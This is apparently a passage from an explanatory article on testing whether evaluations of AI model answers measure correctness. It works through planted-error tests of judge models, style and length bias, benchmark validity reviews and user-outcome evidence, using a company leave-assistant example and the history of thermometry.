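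Research on models' stated confidence gives another reason for caution, though it doesn't test explanations directly. Goloburda and colleagues compared single-answer, several-answer and ambiguous versions of 539 questions. They measured how well a model's confidence identified its bad answers, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is ideal. Averaged over five models, stated confidence scored 0.61 on questions with a single answer. It fell to 0.42 when they added the ambiguous versions and was 0.26 on questions with several valid answers. None of the 16 confidence measures they tested handled all three sources of uncertainty reliably. A developer therefore can't tell from a low confidence score whether the model lacked knowledge or the question was unclear.

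### Automatic error discovery

Testing every failure by hand takes a lot of work, so developers would like a program to sort the failures first. *Towards Automated Error Discovery* (Petrak, Tran and Gurevych, 2025) describes SEEED, a system that can also find types of error for which it has no training examples. A language model summarises the conversation, focusing on signs of an error in the assistant's last message. Two smaller models compute embeddings of the conversation and the summary. The system combines these embeddings and groups them with those of similar cases. If a group matches no known error type, a language model writes a definition for it.

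The researchers tested SEEED on three collections of conversations with labelled errors. The table shows the share of errors SEEED classified correctly when they withheld half of the error types from training.

| Collection | Known types | Unseen types | GPT-4o on the unseen types | Random guessing on the unseen types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEDI | 48% | 22% | 17% | 10% |
| ABCEval | 67% | 62% | 42% | 6% |
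| Soda-Eval | 49% | 30% | 19% | 10% |

SEEED did better than GPT-4o on all three, but it misclassified most of the unseen errors on two of them. SynCID, an older method, was slightly more accurate on the unseen types in ABCEval, at 64%.

Even a perfect classifier of this kind would group replies by type of error, not by cause. A group of replies about the wrong type of leave could include some that came from a poor search and others that came from an ignored message. The company could still use the groups to choose a varied sample of failures for the one-change tests, once people had checked that the cases in each group belonged together.

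## Testing whether the evaluation measures correctness

Evaluators test a judge model against human ratings, but they often trust those ratings only because they look right. If a company shows its raters and its judge only an employee's last message, they can agree closely and still accept a wrong reply to someone who said earlier that they were expecting a child. The company has then measured only how well replies fit the last message.

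Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, argued that psychologists must investigate it whenever no available criterion fully defines the quality they want to measure. They imagined a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. If students with high scores also seem tense to their friends, but the scores are unrelated to career aims, anxiety is the better interpretation.

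Ratings of correctness may partly measure how fluent an answer is, how long it is, or how well it fits the last message. An evaluator can test for this by changing one of these properties and seeing whether the ratings change.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a method of scoring them. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how researchers justify the benchmarks they publish for language models. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and narrowed these to 522 with a keyword search and a language model. Twenty-nine experts read those 522 and kept 445. For each one, they recorded how the paper defined the quality it set out to measure, where the tasks came from, how the researchers scored them, and what evidence supported the paper's claims.

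| What the experts looked for | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of the quality measured | 78.2%, but 47.8% of these definitions were contested |
| Tasks chosen only because they were easy to obtain | 12.3%, and another 27.0% chose some tasks this way |
| Any random sampling of tasks | 17.1% |
| Complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
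| Evidence that the benchmark measures the intended quality | 53.4% |

On these figures, only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. A contested definition is sometimes unavoidable, as with "harmlessness", but readers still need to know which one the researchers used. Convenient tasks can mislead in less obvious ways. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on that exam does not predict how the model would handle larger numbers.

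The review's exact percentages are uncertain because they depend on judgement. When two experts coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 after correction for chance. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without submitting to a conference.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. The right-hand column applies them to the leave assistant.

| Recommendation | Application |
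|---|---|
| Define the quality | State that a correct reply is true, relevant and complete, and score each part |
| Measure only that quality | Score the reply separately from its three-field record |
| Choose representative tasks | Draw questions at random from real conversations, with their earlier messages |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Note that questions from another company's test may assume that company's policy |
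| Prepare for contamination | Keep some questions secret, so that no model can have learned the answers |
| Use statistics | Report the sample size and the margin of error |
| Analyse the errors | Check whether failed replies are really wrong or have only an unusual format |
| Justify the benchmark's validity | Give evidence that the scores reflect how well employees can rely on the replies |

### Changing answers in known ways

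An evaluator who plants errors and counts only how many a judge catches will give full marks to a judge that rejects everything. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, avoided this by pairing each faulty case with its original. The study tested six judge models on the work of AI agents that read patient records and order drugs and tests. Ghafouri took 193 correct runs and made 416 copies with one error each, such as a dose ten times too high or a skipped laboratory test. The judges rated every copy and every original separately. The measure was:

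Δ = (*b*₁₀ − *b*₀₁) / *n*

Here *n* is the number of pairs, *b*₁₀ is the number in which the judge flags only the faulty copy, and *b*₀₁ is the number in which it flags only the original. Judges who saw only the agent's final answer flagged 56% of the correct runs, and their Δ was close to zero. When judges also saw the agent's actions, reasoning and retrieved patient records, Δ rose to 0.75.

In a constructed test of the leave assistant's judge, a personnel officer takes 100 correct replies and plants one error in each.

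| Planted error | Pairs | Altered replies rejected | Originals rejected | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number of days | 25 | 25 | 8 | 0.68 |
| Wrong type of leave | 25 | 24 | 7 | 0.68 |
| Last year's limit | 25 | 22 | 7 | 0.60 |
| Deadline left out | 25 | 14 | 8 | 0.24 |
| Total | 100 | 85 | 30 | 0.55 |

The judge detects 85% of the errors but also rejects 30% of the correct replies. It is especially poor at detecting a missing deadline, so the company should add the deadline to the rubric and run the test again. Ghafouri cites a study of clinical notes in which judges detected added or altered content but were barely better than chance at detecting omissions. An evaluator who planted only false statements would not discover this weakness.

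Ghafouri's judges most often missed errors in which an agent misreported a value from the patient's record. A majority of the six caught only 35% of these errors, even though they had the record. Ghafouri read 40 of the judges' "safe" verdicts, and in nine the judge acknowledged in the explanation that the value contradicted the record. A rule that such a contradiction always means failure might have helped in those nine cases, but more evidence would not have.

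Human raters may reject an altered reply for the wrong reason. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants must locate a planted error before naming its type, so a vague suspicion does not count as finding the error. A company could ask its raters to underline the mistake.

Fluency needs a different test, because raters may accept fluent wrong answers even if they catch errors in plain ones. Suppose an editor rewrites 100 wrong replies in smoother, more confident language, and a personnel officer confirms that every rewrite is still wrong in the same way. One group of raters accepts 20 of the originals, and a similar group accepts 38 of the rewrites. The 18-point rise has a margin of error of about 12 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it, and the ratings partly measure style.

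The officer's check matters because rewriting can accidentally change the content. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) tested judges with rewritten research ideas. People compared 320 rewrites with their sources and found that 93.1% preserved the scientific substance.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured how strongly five judge models prefer formatted or longer text when the content is the same. In one set of answer pairs, only one answer used formatting such as headings and lists. In another set, one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the formatted or longer answer, minus the share in which it preferred the other. An unbiased judge would call every pair a tie and score 0.

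| Judge | Preference for formatting | Preference for length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Four of the five judge models chose the formatted answer 73% to 97% of the time. Formatting might make an answer easier to read, which would be a reason to prefer it, but two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose the formatted answer only 57% of the time on average. All five models are now old, so a company has to test the judge it uses. Because the models differed, it also can't reuse a correction made for another model.

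To test the effect of length on correct answers, an evaluator needs two kinds of shortened reply. Suppose a judge accepts 95 of 100 correct replies. An editor cuts each to half its length without losing content, and the judge accepts 84. The editor then makes another short version of each that leaves out the deadline, and the judge accepts 80. The fall from 95 to 84 is a penalty for brevity alone. The further fall of only 4 points is a more serious problem, because the judge still accepts most of the replies that lack a deadline the employee needs. Soumik's five judges did much better on a similar comparison, preferring the complete answer to one that was cut off in 88% to 100% of pairs.

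### Comparing methods that fail differently

Agreement between two methods is better evidence when they are unlikely to make the same mistakes. Ghafouri compared a majority vote of the six judges with two other methods: a program that checked each run against fixed rules, and the benchmark's original grader, which has reference answers. The table gives the share of planted errors that each method caught.

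| Error | Original grader | Rule checker | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped laboratory test | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Wrong unit | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Wrong clinical code | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Misreported value | 100% | 70% | 35% |
| All eight types | 91% | 71% | 87% |

The rule checker and the judges together caught 97% of the planted errors. By contrast, combining the six judges raised Δ only from 0.81, the best single judge's score, to about 0.85, because the judges mostly made the same mistakes. The checker and judges would probably catch a smaller share of naturally occurring errors, since several types of planted error closely match the checker's rules.

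An evaluator can also use the overlap between two methods to estimate how many errors both have missed. Suppose a judge model finds 40 wrong replies among 1,000, all confirmed by a personnel officer. A separate check, which compares the replies with what the payroll system later allowed, finds 30. Both methods find 24 of the same errors, so together they have found 40 + 30 − 24, or 46. If they miss errors independently, the estimated total is:

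40 × 30 / 24 = 50

The estimate would then be that about four errors remain. But suppose both methods also miss 20 replies to employees who misunderstood the answer and never made a request. The overlap doesn't reflect these 20, so the estimate is far too low.

Two tests can also agree for reasons unrelated to the quality they are supposed to measure. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings that 56 benchmarks gave to 53 models. The rankings from BBQ-accuracy, a benchmark of social bias, correlated more strongly with those from reasoning benchmarks than with those from other bias benchmarks. If the benchmarks measured what they were designed to measure, those on the same subject should agree more than those on different subjects. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format agreed more than those with the same subject.

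A company should therefore compare its correctness ratings with an irrelevant feature, such as reply length, as well as with a measure of correctness. If the ratings correlate 0.3 with the payroll check and 0.6 with the number of words in a reply, they mostly measure length.

### Evidence from what users do

Users' behavior after reading an answer provides evidence independent of the rating. An evaluator can record whether users completed their task, chose correctly or had to ask again. For example, a company could follow 200 employees after they ask its leave assistant a question and check whether each employee's next leave request complies with the policy.

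| Raters' verdict on the reply | Employees | Valid requests |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 160 | 144 (90%) |
| Incorrect | 40 | 14 (35%) |

The difference supports the ratings. If 80% of the requests had been valid in both groups, the ratings would have had no visible connection with what employees did. The company should still reread the 16 accepted replies that preceded invalid requests, since the raters may have missed a mistake or the employees may have misunderstood a true answer.

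*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) compared models' scores when tested alone with the scores of people who used them. It took 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement from MMLU, a widely used benchmark. In the main study, 650 online workers each answered some questions alone and others with a chatbot, and earned a bonus for every correct answer. The researchers randomly assigned each worker to GPT-4o or the weaker Llama 3.1 8B, and either to go straight to the chatbot or to try each question alone first. They also gave each model every question 50 times without a user.

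The models' own scores predicted the users' results poorly. When a model had to reply with a single letter, as in many benchmark tests, its accuracy differed from its users' accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points. Letting it answer freely reduced the difference to 10 points. When the models answered freely without users, GPT-4o's accuracy was 25 points higher than Llama's. The gap between their users was only 9 points when people went straight to the chatbot, and 5 when people tried the question themselves first.

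To see why, Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations in which the user gave a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o had always answered correctly by itself. GPT-4o had given the right answer in only 36% of them, no clear answer in 43%, and a wrong answer in 21%. In 69% of these conversations, the user's first real message was not a close copy of the question, and users often left out information the model needed. Users sometimes helped the model too. In conversations where users correctly answered questions that GPT-4o almost always failed by itself, GPT-4o had given them the right answer 49% of the time.

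These shares are estimates because another instance of GPT-4o classified the conversations. The models are old and the workers had not chosen the questions, so the gap may be different for newer assistants. But the comparison shows a weakness in any evaluation that uses only complete, carefully worded questions. The leave assistant could score perfectly on "Does parental leave carry over?" and still fail the employee who types "Can I carry my leave over?"

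The randomised trial *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* scored users' own diagnoses. Half of the 68 medical students could consult a language model. Those students chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. This is strong evidence that the model helped them, but it does not show how often the model's answers were correct. Students may recognise and reject a bad suggestion that a member of the public would accept.

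A correct answer makes a good outcome more likely but doesn't guarantee it. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), receiving a correct answer from a chatbot greatly improved people's own accuracy when they searched for information. However, all the measured factors together, including whether the chatbot's answer was correct, explained only about 19% of the variation in people's accuracy.

Having to ask again is also a weak signal that an answer was wrong. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reanalysed 399 conversations in which people answered factual questions with a model's help. Users sent an average of 5.60 messages when they ended with a wrong answer and 4.52 when they ended with a right one. Hard questions may have caused both the extra messages and the errors.

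Outcomes have other limits as evidence of correctness:

- Luck: a person who guesses on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time. An employee who gets a wrong reply about carrying leave over may use it all before the deadline anyway.
- User error: in the 36% of conversations where GPT-4o gave the right answer but the user chose a wrong one, the outcome was bad although the model had answered correctly.
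- Delay: the expectant employee may not discover the mistake for months, by which time the company may have changed both the policy and the assistant.
- Unreported harm: an employee who loses leave may never learn that the reply was wrong, or may not complain.

Real complaints can still supply difficult test cases. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* tested a program that advises patients how urgently they need care, using cases reported to regulators because the original assessment was wrong. The program was accurate in 91% of them. Such cases are more realistic than invented ones, but they leave out unreported harms.

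Researchers also often measure what people say they would do, which is easier than tracking what they do. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review, notes that the evidence on whether people follow chatbots' medical advice and seek care comes largely from stated intentions.

### The objection that every check ends in human judgement

All these tests depend on a person's judgement that a planted error is an error, that a rewrite keeps the content, or that a leave request is valid. A sceptic can object that the evaluator is only replacing one unproven judgement with another. Desai and colleagues face the same problem with benchmarks. Few, if any, have been shown to be valid, so a researcher who compares a new benchmark with an old one may be using a bad one as the standard.

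A planted-error test uses an easy judgement to check a harder one. A personnel officer who changes "five days" to "fifty days" in a correct reply knows that the new version is wrong, but finding the same error in an unfamiliar reply takes more attention. The test does not help when the officer has misunderstood the policy, because the planted "error" may then be correct.

A more general reply comes from the philosophy of measurement. Early makers of thermometers had no true standard to check their instruments against. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on a book by the philosopher Hasok Chang, gives readings from thermometers filled with different liquids. They all agreed at 0 and 100 degrees, but when the mercury thermometer showed 50, the alcohol one showed 44 and the water one 26. An experimenter seemed to need an already accurate thermometer to find out which liquid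 expanded evenly as it warmed.

According to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable*, the nineteenth-century experimenter Henri Victor Regnault made progress by asking the more modest question of whether thermometers of the same type remained comparable with one another. An experimenter can reject a type that fails this test without knowing the true temperature.

Hasok Chang calls the wider process epistemic iteration. People start with an imperfect method, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the original. For temperature, the first method was touch. Early thermoscopes showed whether something was warmer or colder but had no numbered scale, and people trusted them because the readings broadly matched what they felt. Thermoscopes could then correct touch. Lukewarm water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one, but the thermoscope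 gives the same reading. Numbered thermometers later refined the thermoscope.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains why philosophers such as Chang do not consider this circle vicious. Scientists could not settle what temperature was and how to measure it one at a time, so they improved both answers together. The evidence of progress was that their theories and instruments became more consistent with each other.

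Cronbach and Meehl had used the thermometer to make a similar point about psychological tests. Psychologists first valued Binet's intelligence test because its scores tended to agree with teachers' opinions. Once they trusted the test enough, they could use it to question a teacher's opinion of a particular child.

An evaluation can improve in the same way, even if none of its checks is infallible. Suppose the company starts with raters who see the whole conversation, and uses their ratings to choose a judge model. The judge rejects several replies that the raters accepted, and a personnel officer finds that the raters had relied on an expired clause. The company corrects the ratings and gives raters the current policy. Later, it traces invalid leave requests to replies that employees had misunderstood but both the raters and the judge had accepted, so it adds a criterion that every reply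 must name the type of leave.

The comparison with thermometers fails when the checks share an error. Thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water gave different readings, so experimenters knew that something was wrong. Raters and judge models may both prefer fluent answers, and may both be missing the same relevant message or policy. More rounds of correction will then only make them agree more closely on the wrong answer, unless the company brings in outside evidence, such as the employee's own explanation of what they meant by the question.

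Thermometer makers also had help from physics. Cronbach and Meehl point out that samples of the same material melt at nearly the same thermometer reading, and that the kinetic theory of heat eventually explained why mercury expands. An evaluator has no comparable theory for working out what an employee meant or how much a complete answer should include.

People may disagree about which verdict is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes "Ballung" concepts, such as poverty, whose scope is fuzzy and depends on context. Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt argue that no single scale can measure such a concept without losing some of its meaning. Completeness may be similar, in that using a more accurate judge model will not settle whether a reply about parental leave should also mention unpaid leave. The company can report a score under each standard of completeness, or choose one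 and explain why.

The problem remains if evaluators leave the choice to raters' intuitions. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Anna Alexandrova argues that well-being researchers often defeat the purpose of construct validation by relying on respondents' everyday beliefs instead of developing a theory of what well-being is. An evaluator who asks raters whether a reply is "correct" without defining the word makes the same mistake.
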